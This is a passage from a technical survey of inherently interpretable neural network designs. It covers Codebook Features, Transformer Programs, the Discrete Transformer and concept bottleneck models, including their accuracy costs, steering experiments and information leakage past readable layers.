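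The strongest evidence comes from swapping codes. During a run, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active state codes in the feed-forward layers with those for a different state and let the network finish. Across 500 random transitions, the model's predictions moved almost entirely to those for the new state. When they swapped in codes for a state plus a digit, the predictions became nearly identical to the new state's. Swapping codes in a single feed-forward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. So the codes have the effects expected from their labels, but several layers hold copies of the same information. This model also makes far more errors than the original, and they did not repeat the analysis on the k = 128 model, which makes almost as few errors as the original.

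### The price in language models

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on simple children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The larger model has 16 attention heads per layer, so one codebook per head makes 384 codebooks. Fine-tuning ran for about 490 million tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary model with 160 million parameters from the same family.

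| Model trained on Wikipedia articles | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 50.52% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 8 | 46.68% |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 64 | 48.44% |
| 410M, feed-forward blocks, k = 100 | 42.47% |
| 410M, feed-forward blocks in 16 chunks, k = 64 | 48.46% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the k = 8 attention model. In a summary of the work, they put the usual loss of accuracy at less than 5%, and this model lost 3.8 percentage points. That is as large as the loss from using a model with well under half the parameters. The one-layer model lost less accuracy. With k = 8 on its attention heads it reached 57.91%, compared with 59.27% for ordinary fine-tuning, and with k = 100 on the feed-forward block it matched ordinary fine-tuning.

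Codebooks also slow the model down, because every head compares its output with 10,000 codes for every token. On an A100 GPU, the speed of the 410M model fell by 69%, from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, raised it to 7.2, still less than half the original speed. A 70M model lost about half its speed without FAISS and 35% with it. Codebooks also increase storage. A head's output has 64 numbers, so 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes add about 246 million numbers to a model with 410 million parameters.

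Another set of runs tests whether codes have to be part of training. When the whole 410M network trained together with its attention codebooks, accuracy was 46.16%. When the network stayed frozen and only the codebooks trained, on the same loss, it was 31.22%. When the codebooks learned only to reconstruct the frozen network's activations, as a codebook fitted after training does, it was 28.35%. All three versions are discrete, so most of the 18-point gap must come from letting the network adapt to its codes. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every version thoroughly, but differences in tuning are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap measures only how well a network runs on its codes. Someone who fits a codebook to a frozen model, as Garg and colleagues do, can keep using the original activations without losing accuracy. The runs also don't show which kind of code is easier to interpret.

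### Codes in English text

In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, names beginning with B and units of area. To test such codes, they wrote a search pattern for each, such as a "2" followed by three more digits, and measured the code's precision, which is how often its activations matched the pattern. They then compared each code with the best neuron at the same recall, as they had for the finite-state machine. The codes' precision was more than 30% higher on average.

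The test somewhat favours codes. Tamkin and colleagues picked codes that already looked interpretable and wrote patterns to suit them, though they also searched every neuron in the network for one that matched the patterns as well. The test covers only codes with simple patterns, and a code need not activate on the relevant word. In the story model, a code for fighting could activate on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because the network stores information on neighbouring tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

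Most codes in the one-layer story model had an understandable meaning, but many in the 24-layer model did not, which is a serious limit on the method. A Stanford AI Lab post about the work leaves open whether people could make sense of these codes with more effort.

Topic steering tests whether codes affect what the model writes. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that activate on more than half the tokens of a passage and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model generated text. In the milder version, each topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in its codebook. In the stronger version, copies of the topic code replaced all eight. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text mentioned the topic.

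| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Given the prompt "The war was fought", the model normally wrote about 1914, but it described a game's release and reviews when the video-game codes were activated. In the story model, steering raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

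The scoring used a crude keyword count, so any text containing "game" was classed as being about video games, and "league" or "player" was enough for football. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 texts per condition, and the steered stories were often incoherent. Even so, the codes clearly have an effect. For video games, the milder version changed only 18 of more than 3,000 active codes per token, and the topic appeared in over half the texts. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding vectors to their activations, so steering alone does not justify the drawbacks of codebooks. Their practical advantage is that the user does not have to search for a suitable layer and strength.

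### What a larger k does to readability

With k = 1, a single code number describes everything a block passes on. The k = 8 model has eight active codes in each of 384 codebooks, or 3,072 per token, and at k = 64 there are 24,576 per token. The k = 128 model of the finite-state machine activates as many codes in each feed-forward layer as that layer has neurons.

Tamkin and colleagues calculate the most a codebook can transmit from the number of ways to choose k codes out of C:

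bits = ⌈log₂ (C choose k)⌉.

For 10,000 codes, the formula gives 14 bits for k = 1, 91 for k = 8 and 804 for k = 100. Codebook Features compares these figures with a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, which holds 16,384 bits. Eight codes cut that by a factor of 180, in line with the "more than 100" in the paper's summary. But each codebook in the analysed model replaces the output of one head, which holds only 64 × 16 = 1,024 bits, so eight codes reduce it about 11-fold. At k = 64, the formula gives 555 bits, and the reduction is less than twofold. The models that recover most of the lost accuracy use codebooks that restrict the network much less.

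A larger k also gives the network more ways to store information in combinations of codes. One argument for codes is that each is either on or off, so a network cannot store information in weak activations that people tend to ignore. But it could store information in combinations that people overlook instead. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that codes 1 and 2 together might stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together for cars. They expect the simple rule for choosing codes to make elaborate combinations difficult, but they did not test this.

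An experiment on frozen models gives some reason for doubt. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained variants of sparse autoencoders whose features could only be on or off. The average feature became easier to describe, but the error grew. Some on-or-off features activated on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no feature with variable strength activated on more than a tenth of them. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the on-or-off features scored slightly worse than ordinary ones. They suspect that the information in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. A network trained together with its codes might adapt better, but the story model also uses its codes very unevenly, with a few active extremely often and most hardly ever.

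### Where the bottleneck is

Each codebook is a strict bottleneck for its own head or block, which can output only codes, but information can still bypass any single codebook through the residual stream. This is why swapping the state code in one feed-forward layer had so little effect.

Together, the codebooks on the attention heads form a bottleneck for information that moves between tokens, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves such information, and here it all arrives as codes. The feed-forward blocks in the analysed 410M model have no codebooks and add continuous vectors to the stream, but each block computes its vector only from what is already in the stream at that token. The stream starts with the token's own embedding, and everything from other tokens has entered it as codes. The token and its attention codes therefore completely determine the final prediction.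 Codebooks on the feed-forward blocks alone don't guarantee this, because the heads then carry continuous vectors between tokens.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. By the formula above, 384 codebooks with eight active codes each can carry almost 35,000 bits per token, about twice as much as the residual stream's vector. A full record of the codes therefore leaves nothing out, but it is a list of 3,072 numbers, many with no known meaning, and it does not describe how the feed-forward blocks combine them. An explanation that cites the 18 video-game codes covers a small part of the list. Experiments show that those codes can change the topic, but do not rule out that the remaining codes also carry information about it.

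Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024), in *CodeUnlearn*, tried to close the gap by moving the codebook. They placed a single codebook after the attention output joins the residual stream, so that everything in the stream at that layer passes through it. They argue that separate codebooks for each head bring superposition back, because the heads' codes act in combination and each contribution is hard to trace. They used T5-small, a small translation model, with 25,000 codes in the third layer of its encoder. One code per token reduced performance too much, so they used eight.

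Wu and colleagues tried to make the model forget a topic by deleting its codes. They compared passages about the topic with copies in which they had replaced the topic word, and deleted the codes that were significantly more common in the originals. Deleting less than 1% of the codebook was enough to damage translations on the topic, but it damaged other translations too. They measured the damage as a share of what the model had gained from training on the task. On one standard measure of translation quality, deleting the codes for "captain" lowered the score by 72% of the gain on passages with that word and by 10% elsewhere. For the name "Julien", the figures were 113% and 66%. In one sentence, the model replaced Julien with "M. Rochester". The deleted codes evidently carried information about more than their topic, even though information could not bypass this codebook.

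### Criticism and later designs

A bottleneck alone also does not make codes meaningful. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined a game-playing agent that encodes each image of its world as entries from a list of 512 codes. For each code, they found the parts of the image that influenced it most and measured how similar those parts were. A handful of codes consistently matched things such as grass, water or stone, but most were barely more consistent than randomly chosen image regions. Eaton and colleagues point out that every code in this agent draws on the whole image and that training only optimizes the codes to reconstruct the image together, so a single code has no incentive to represent a single object. Their similarity measure relied on a network trained on photographs, which may work poorly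 on blocky game graphics, but their explanation does not depend on that measure.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) criticise Codebook Features for slowing models down and for relying mostly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. Their method also selects a few units, but only during training, when the network learns to work with just its most relevant neurons and attention units. They then remove the selection, which leaves an ordinary transformer that runs at full speed. In a very small model trained on stories, a standard tool needed as few as 30 connections to trace one grammatical task, instead of 79. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 13–22%. The finished model has no codes to read, however, so researchers still have to analyse it with post hoc tools.

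Nobody has shown how Codebook Features behaves in a model much larger than 410 million parameters, and Gao and colleagues call this an open question in their 2026 survey. Steerling, a larger language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), uses a layer of more than 100,000 human-understandable concepts instead of learned codebooks.

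## Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer: networks that convert to code

In Codebook Features, the computations between the codes are still those of an ordinary network. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts these computations as well. Every internal variable in these networks takes one of a limited number of values, and every operation is a rule, a count or a lookup table. After training, a converter rewrites the network as a Python program that computes the same function. Only the last step, which turns the variables into an answer, keeps ordinary learned weights.

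The programs follow RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 for describing what transformers can compute. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks with a known structure for testing interpretability tools. Friedman and colleagues work in the opposite direction, training the network on data and then converting it to code.

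### Variables in separate slots

Each component of a Transformer Program appends its output to the residual stream vector instead of adding it, so every variable has its own slot. A typical slot has k entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so it holds one of k values. The first two slots hold the token and its position, and each attention head appends another.

During training, each head learns which three variables to use as its query, key and value, along with a table that maps each possible query value to one key value. At each position, the head looks up the key value paired with the query value there, finds the nearest position with that key value, and copies the value variable from it. If no position matches, the head copies from the marker at the start of the sequence. Copying from a single position in this way is called hard attention. An ordinary head returns a weighted average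 over many positions, but the next rule could not use an average of "a" and "b" because it is not a token.

Other heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one. A feed-forward layer takes two variables and returns one. If each input has k possible values, there are only k² pairs, so the converter can run the layer on all of them and print the results as a lookup table.

Friedman and colleagues train a relaxed version of these choices with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, and then keep the most probable option for each choice. After that, the rules are fixed, but the values in the slots and the positions that heads copy from still depend on the input. The residual stream contains only the program's variables, so the design has no side channel.

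### A program with two attention heads

The simplest example learns a small lookup task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The network has two layers with one head each, and its program made no errors on the test set. In essence, it applies two rules:

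1. Copy the token from the previous position.
2. Find the nearest earlier position where rule 1 copied the current letter, and copy the token at that position.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by rule 1 | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Copied by rule 2 | – | start | – | start | – | 2 | – | 1 |

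The letter at position 7 is "a". Rule 1 copied an "a" to position 2, so rule 2 copies the token at position 2, which is 1. The "b" at position 3 has no earlier match, so rule 2 copies the start marker, and the output layer returns "unknown". Anthropic researchers had already identified this pair of steps, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

The Python code is longer than the two rules because it lists the positions and letters case by case. It also mistakenly has position 9 copy from position 0 instead of position 8. This error does no harm, because position 9 is always the last letter and rule 2 needs only the copies at number positions.

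### Accuracy on harder tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for two bracket-matching tasks and eight for the others. They reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and also tested addition with one- and two-digit numbers. They also measured how often the whole answer was correct.

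| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Match two types of bracket | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |

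These results come from the best of many training runs. On another counting task, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 32% to 97.5% depending on the random seed. Lee and colleagues later raised accuracy on addition to 76.3%, mainly by changing the mix of training examples and enlarging the model, but the resulting program still computed 19 + 22 as 31.

Accuracy also falls as inputs grow. When Friedman and colleagues increased both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from eight to 16, Transformer Programs lost more accuracy than standard transformers. The gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

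The main obstacle seems to be training. A person can write a program that reverses a sequence of any length using two layers with one attention head each. The first head finds the length, a feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. Networks with this structure can express the solution, but from random starting weights they got only 23–24% of the tokens right on the larger version of the task, because gradient descent didn't find the right attention rules. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention rules and the choice of input variables by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to between 81% and 99.9%. With the second head's rule left random, it was 19–40%.

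Like the decoder that van den Oord and colleagues trained with softened codes, these networks can come to depend on blends. In one addition run, Lee and colleagues extracted a program when the relaxed network got 90.5% of whole answers right, and the program got 14.2% right. By the end of the run, after the temperature had fallen further, accuracy was 56.1%.

### Reading long programs

Readable code does help with finding faults. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs passed every test, but a verification tool found that it returned "six" when the input contained seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its output layer had no option for seven because no training example had that answer. After they added examples with high counts, all five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

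Their frequency-ranking program was harder to explain. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. It had counted the four 4s correctly, and 3 was narrowly ahead for second place until the output layer multiplied this count by its learned weights. That lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. The direct cause of the error was therefore the output layer's weights, the only part of the program that is not discrete. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not recover the overall algorithm of the full program, which has 2,145 lines and 96 learned components.

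Learned programs are often much longer than the task requires. The reversal method described above fits in three statements, but the best learned program for reversal had 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning. A sorting program of about 300 lines used many partial clues instead of one general method. One of its heads checked for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it found the number, the output layer raised that number's score. Each rule is easy to read, but the correct order comes from many of them together.

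In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make the programs shorter and more accurate. They changed the relaxation so that training moves towards sparser choices, and let heads blend their rules with a continuous score. On a task that sorts questions by type, program length fell from 5,520 lines to 827, counting active rules and operations as lines, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a head that blends a rule with a score may be harder to follow than one with a longer list of rules. The accuracy gains may also not be robust. Lai-Dang and colleagues reported that accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, but when Lee and colleagues implemented the changes, it fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

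### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs are long partly because they treat numbers as categories. Copying from the previous position takes a separate case for each position, because no rule can express "position minus one". The Discrete Transformer, introduced in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the separate slots but stores one ordinary number in each. Its attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks do the arithmetic, each usually taking two numbers from the same position and returning one. The answer is a weighted sum of all the slots.

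In the Discrete Transformer, the choices of which slots each component reads and which position each head copies from are discrete, but the numbers remain continuous. Training starts with blends of the options and gradually moves to single choices as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues observed that the error dropped before the choices settled.

Converting a Discrete Transformer to code is less direct than converting a Transformer Program. Its feed-forward networks accept any number, so they can't be written out as finite lookup tables. Zhang and colleagues instead record each network's inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits them. They also test whether each attention head usually copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. This method therefore still recovers the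 formulas after training, although the network's design makes that easier, and the formulas can differ from what the network computes.

One task was to output 1 if the current bit x and the previous bit p differ, and 0 if they match. The extracted program contained one useful formula from a feed-forward network:

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61.

Its output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. This expands to approximately 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to x + p − 2xp. The simplified formula gives exactly 0 for equal bits and 1 for different bits.

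The Discrete Transformer was tested on 29 tasks, 24 of which have whole-number answers. The programs extracted from it scored a perfect 1.00 on 20 of those 24. They scored 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on checking brackets, 0.67 on binary division by three and 0.02 on simulating motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, an earlier method from Michaud and colleagues that recovers programs from recurrent networks after training, scored 1.00 on 21 of the same 24, so building discreteness into the network gave no clear gain in accuracy on these tasks. The other five tasks involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. MIPS cannot handle these, but the Discrete Transformer's programs solved them with typical errors below 0.01.

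The tasks suit the method, partly because Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules symbolic regression could not express, such as recognising palindromes. For tasks that require memory, the network also receives its earlier outputs, so to compute a running total it only has to add the next number to the latest total. The extracted program finds that number by copying from nine places back. This works when ten inputs precede the totals, as in training, but nine would be the wrong distance for a longer sequence.

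Readable parts let researchers steer which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally learned an arithmetic formula. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it instead learned to copy the larger number with an attention head.

### Discrete states and larger inputs

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) had earlier found that discrete states can help a network handle inputs far larger than those in training. They trained networks to carry out six graph algorithms step by step, including Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. At each step, every node and edge is in one of a fixed set of states, and hard attention gives each node exactly one message. Quantities such as edge lengths are kept separate from the states. The network can use them to choose between messages, and it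 can copy, add or increment them, but the states determine which of these operations it performs.

The training graphs had at most 16 nodes. On test graphs with up to 1,600 nodes, the discrete networks scored 100% for all six algorithms. For shortest paths, the better of two continuous networks solved 89.5% of 16-node graphs completely, 3.3% of 80-node graphs and none with 160 nodes or more. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discrete states from their design, it did no better than the continuous networks.

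This is probably because small errors in a continuous network accumulate over many steps until its vectors no longer resemble any in training. Selecting a state from a fixed list removes these errors at each step, unless they are large enough to change the selection. The finite list also makes it possible to prove a network correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this by checking the possible state transitions against the original algorithm, so the network is guaranteed to give the right answer on graphs of any size.

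But the training data specified the correct states after every step, so the networks learned to execute a known algorithm rather than discover one. Without this supervision, no network reached a perfect score even on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from a starting node. The best ones mostly used their k states to label distances from the start, and failed at distances greater than k. The result supports using discrete states to execute an algorithm reliably, but these networks failed to find the algorithm themselves, as Transformer Programs also tend to.

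### Obstacles to larger models

Nobody has converted a large language model to code in this way. In their largest text experiments, Friedman and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of at most 64 words. Their program for finding names in news articles had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer and 66.2 for a method that ignores context. On three of their four text classification tasks, a simple classifier based on word counts came within 1.2 points of the Transformer Program, so those three tasks are weak evidence that the programs can capture how words combine.

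The variables for words were not always easy to interpret either, because a discrete variable can be as polysemantic as a neuron. The network described each word with a few variables of 32 or 64 values, instead of using a separate value for each of 10,000 words. In the name-finding program, one value covered "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but another covered "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper".

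Separate slots also make each token's representation larger. A program that uses only attention, with L layers, H heads per layer and k values per variable, needs (2 + L × H) × k numbers per token. With 32 values per variable and the 384 heads of Tamkin and colleagues' 410M model, a program would need 12,352 numbers per token, compared with 1,024 in the original model. Codebook Features started from the original model's weights, but a program could not, because an ordinary model has no separate slots or rule tables.

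Simple operations can require many layers or large tables. Hard attention cannot average over several positions in one step. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding n-digit numbers uses n + 2 layers, and their program for frequency ranking needs a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V for sequences of length N and V possible values. More efficient programs may exist. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their design may need more layers as sequences get longer. Checking the finished code is also slow. For one counting program, Lee and colleagues' verification tool took about 100 minutes on seven-token inputs and had not finished after eight hours on eight-token inputs, so they ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length.

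For small tasks, the constraints may not be necessary to obtain code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting programs from ordinary transformers after training. The method often recovered a short, readable program from small GPT-2-style models that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. These models could use continuous vectors throughout, but some still learned simple algorithms.

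## Concept bottleneck models: how information gets past a readable layer

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the concepts mean before training, whereas in Codebook Features and Transformer Programs, training determines what each code means and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. It splits a network into two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease from motion-sensor data, with "increased tremors" as a concept.

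Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as for the answer. The labels let people check whether a concept is correct, which nobody can do for a code that a network invented. Users can also overwrite a wrong concept and have the second part recompute the answer. But someone has to supply the labels, and the list of concepts may omit something that the answer depends on.

### What a value of 0.62 can reveal

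Most concept bottleneck models use soft concepts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose every patient in a sample has increased tremors, so the correct value is always 1. Half of them have Parkinson's disease, and the other half have a faster tremor with a different cause. The first part of the network outputs 0.97 for the Parkinson's patients and 0.62 for the others, because its training data included fewer fast tremors. The second part can diagnose every patient correctly by learning that 0.62 means "not Parkinson's". A person who reads 0.62 as "probably has increased tremors" would miss this, because the concept's name refers only to the presence of a tremor, not its speed.

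This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the soft values ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the hard values c give:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing only that a patient has tremors leaves two equally likely diagnoses, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The soft values remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

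Leakage also interferes with interventions. If a doctor corrects 0.62 to the true value of 1, the diagnosis changes from right to wrong, because the second part has learned to associate values near 1 with Parkinson's.

Hard concepts, which are always 0 or 1, stop information from getting through this way. Both groups of patients get a 1, so the second part can only guess between the diagnoses. But rounding is not enough if both parts train together, since the first part could learn to output 0 for the fast tremors, which is incorrect but helps the second part tell the diagnoses apart. Training the parts independently, with the correct concept labels as the second part's input, is safer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because the two parts cannot adapt to each other.

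### Concepts that should have been useless

Mahinpei and colleagues detected leakage by giving a model concepts that should not have helped it. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to report whether each remaining image was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then predicted from the two reported probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without leakage.

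The first network never received the odd-or-even labels, so joint training was not the cause. Its probabilities depended on how closely each image resembled a four or a five, so they carried a good deal of information about the image. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same pattern on artificial data with uninformative concepts, where accuracy was high with soft concepts but fell to about 50% with hard ones.

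An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three random numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had labelled concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but none for the third. If the first two signs agree, they determine the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third sign, and a model without that sign can only guess, so the true concept values allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model with soft concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding an unlabelled unit to represent the missing sign did not solve the problem. The unit matched that sign in some runs but not in others, and the labelled outputs still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7.

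Hard concepts can also carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues generated meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and recording which side of each plane an image fell on. They used these concepts to predict whether digits were odd or even.

| Meaningless concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
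| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding lowered accuracy by 14 points at 100 concepts, but the rounded values still did far better than guessing, because a long list of yes-or-no answers narrows down which image produced it. Likewise, the 3,072 active codes per token in Tamkin and colleagues' language model narrow down which input produced them.

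When the concepts are meaningful, how much accuracy hard values lose depends on how complete the list of concepts is. In the task with three numbers, the highest possible accuracy with hard values is 75% if the list includes the signs of two numbers and 100% if it includes all three. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore suggest using the gap between soft and hard accuracy as a diagnostic. A large gap can mean that the list needs different or more precise concepts.

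### Adding a side channel

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the concepts hard and added a side channel of unnamed hard values to carry the missing information. The model also predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. In the task with three numbers, a one-bit side channel could represent the third sign and raise the limit from 75% to 100% without distorting the two named concepts.

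*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that side channels make hard models more accurate but harder to interpret and correct. If a user changes "increased tremors" from 1 to 0, the side channel may still contain evidence of the tremor, and the diagnosis may hardly change. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this by modelling the concepts and the side channel as jointly Gaussian. When a user corrects a concept, the model also updates the side-channel values that correlate with it. With standardised values and a correlation of 0.6, raising a concept by 1 raises the expected side-channel value by 0.6. Corrections then have more effect, but the method relies on the side channel containing information about the named concepts, so a concept's named value still doesn't hold all the information about it.

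Other models recover accuracy by representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage, because a vector can hold more information than its concept's name describes.

### CB-LLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the concept bottleneck design to text classification and then to text generation. For classification, ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, and a small model scored how well each concept matched each text. Sun and colleagues then set the score to zero for any concept that belonged to a different class from the text. On Yelp reviews, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary classifier.

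The correction also puts information about the correct class into the concept labels. A positive review gets a zero for "overpriced" even if the reviewer complains about the price, so part of the gain may be leakage. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the trained model, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found complaints about price in 79% of them. In the rest, the concept was probably responding to something else, unless the language model missed the complaint.

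For text generation, they modified Llama 3 8B. A handful of concepts cannot determine the next word, so they placed an unsupervised layer beside the concept layer and fed both into the final layer. This side channel could let the model bypass the concept layer. To prevent that, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer's output, and trained the unsupervised layer to make those predictions uniform across concepts. They discarded the classifier after training.

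They tested the result by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generating text, and using another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept detected correctly, no adversarial training | Steering succeeds, no adversarial training | Steering succeeds, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.8% | 57% | 82% |
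| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.2% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 99.3% | 21% | 76% |

On DBpedia, the model without adversarial training detected the topic almost perfectly, but setting the topic by hand worked only 21% of the time, compared with 7% by chance, so the output mostly depended on something other than the concept layer. Adversarial training hardly changed detection but gave the concepts much more influence over the output. On film reviews, it raised the perplexity of the generated text from 59 to 116, compared with 85 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. It made little difference to perplexity on the other datasets, although on Yelp both versions had about twice the perplexity of the ordinary model.

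High steering scores show that a concept can control the topic when it is set to 100, an extreme value, but they don't measure how much the concepts contribute to the text in normal use. With at most 14 concepts, most of the information about which word comes next still has to pass through the unsupervised layer.

### Steerling

Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a far longer list. The company Guide Labs built a pipeline that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with 33,732 named concepts. The model also learns 101,196 concepts that have no labels. For each token, it splits the final vector h into three parts:

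h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unlabelled ones, and ε is whatever remains of the original vector. The final layer is linear, so each part makes an exact, separate contribution to the score of every possible token. Because ε includes everything the concepts miss, the concept layer doesn't block any information. Its value as an explanation therefore depends on how much of the contribution to those scores training has shifted from ε to the concepts.

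Guide Labs measures this with a score called concept contribution. If K, U and E are the contributions of the three parts to a token's score, then

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|).

Average concept contribution was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it, counting unlabelled concepts as well as named ones. With K = 1, U = 7 and E = 1, concept contribution is 0.89, although the named concepts contribute only a ninth of the total. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also be high when K and U cancel. If K = 5, U = −5 and E = 1, the token's whole score comes from the remainder, but concept contribution is 0.91.

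Removing ε is a more direct test. Guide Labs' post *Steerling-8B* reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. The company also trained a smaller model without ε from the start. That model scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings where guessing gives 25%, compared with 36% for the same model trained with ε. So ε seems to matter more for training than for running the finished model. Neither test isolates the named concepts, because both leave the unlabelled ones in place.

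Steerling's concept values are probabilities, so the leakage in the tremor example can occur too. To limit it, Guide Labs replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels at least half the time during pretraining. In a trial with smaller models, letting this share fall to zero did not change benchmark results, but it lowered a language model's rating of how well the concepts' names matched the words they promoted from 3.7 to about 2.6 out of 5.

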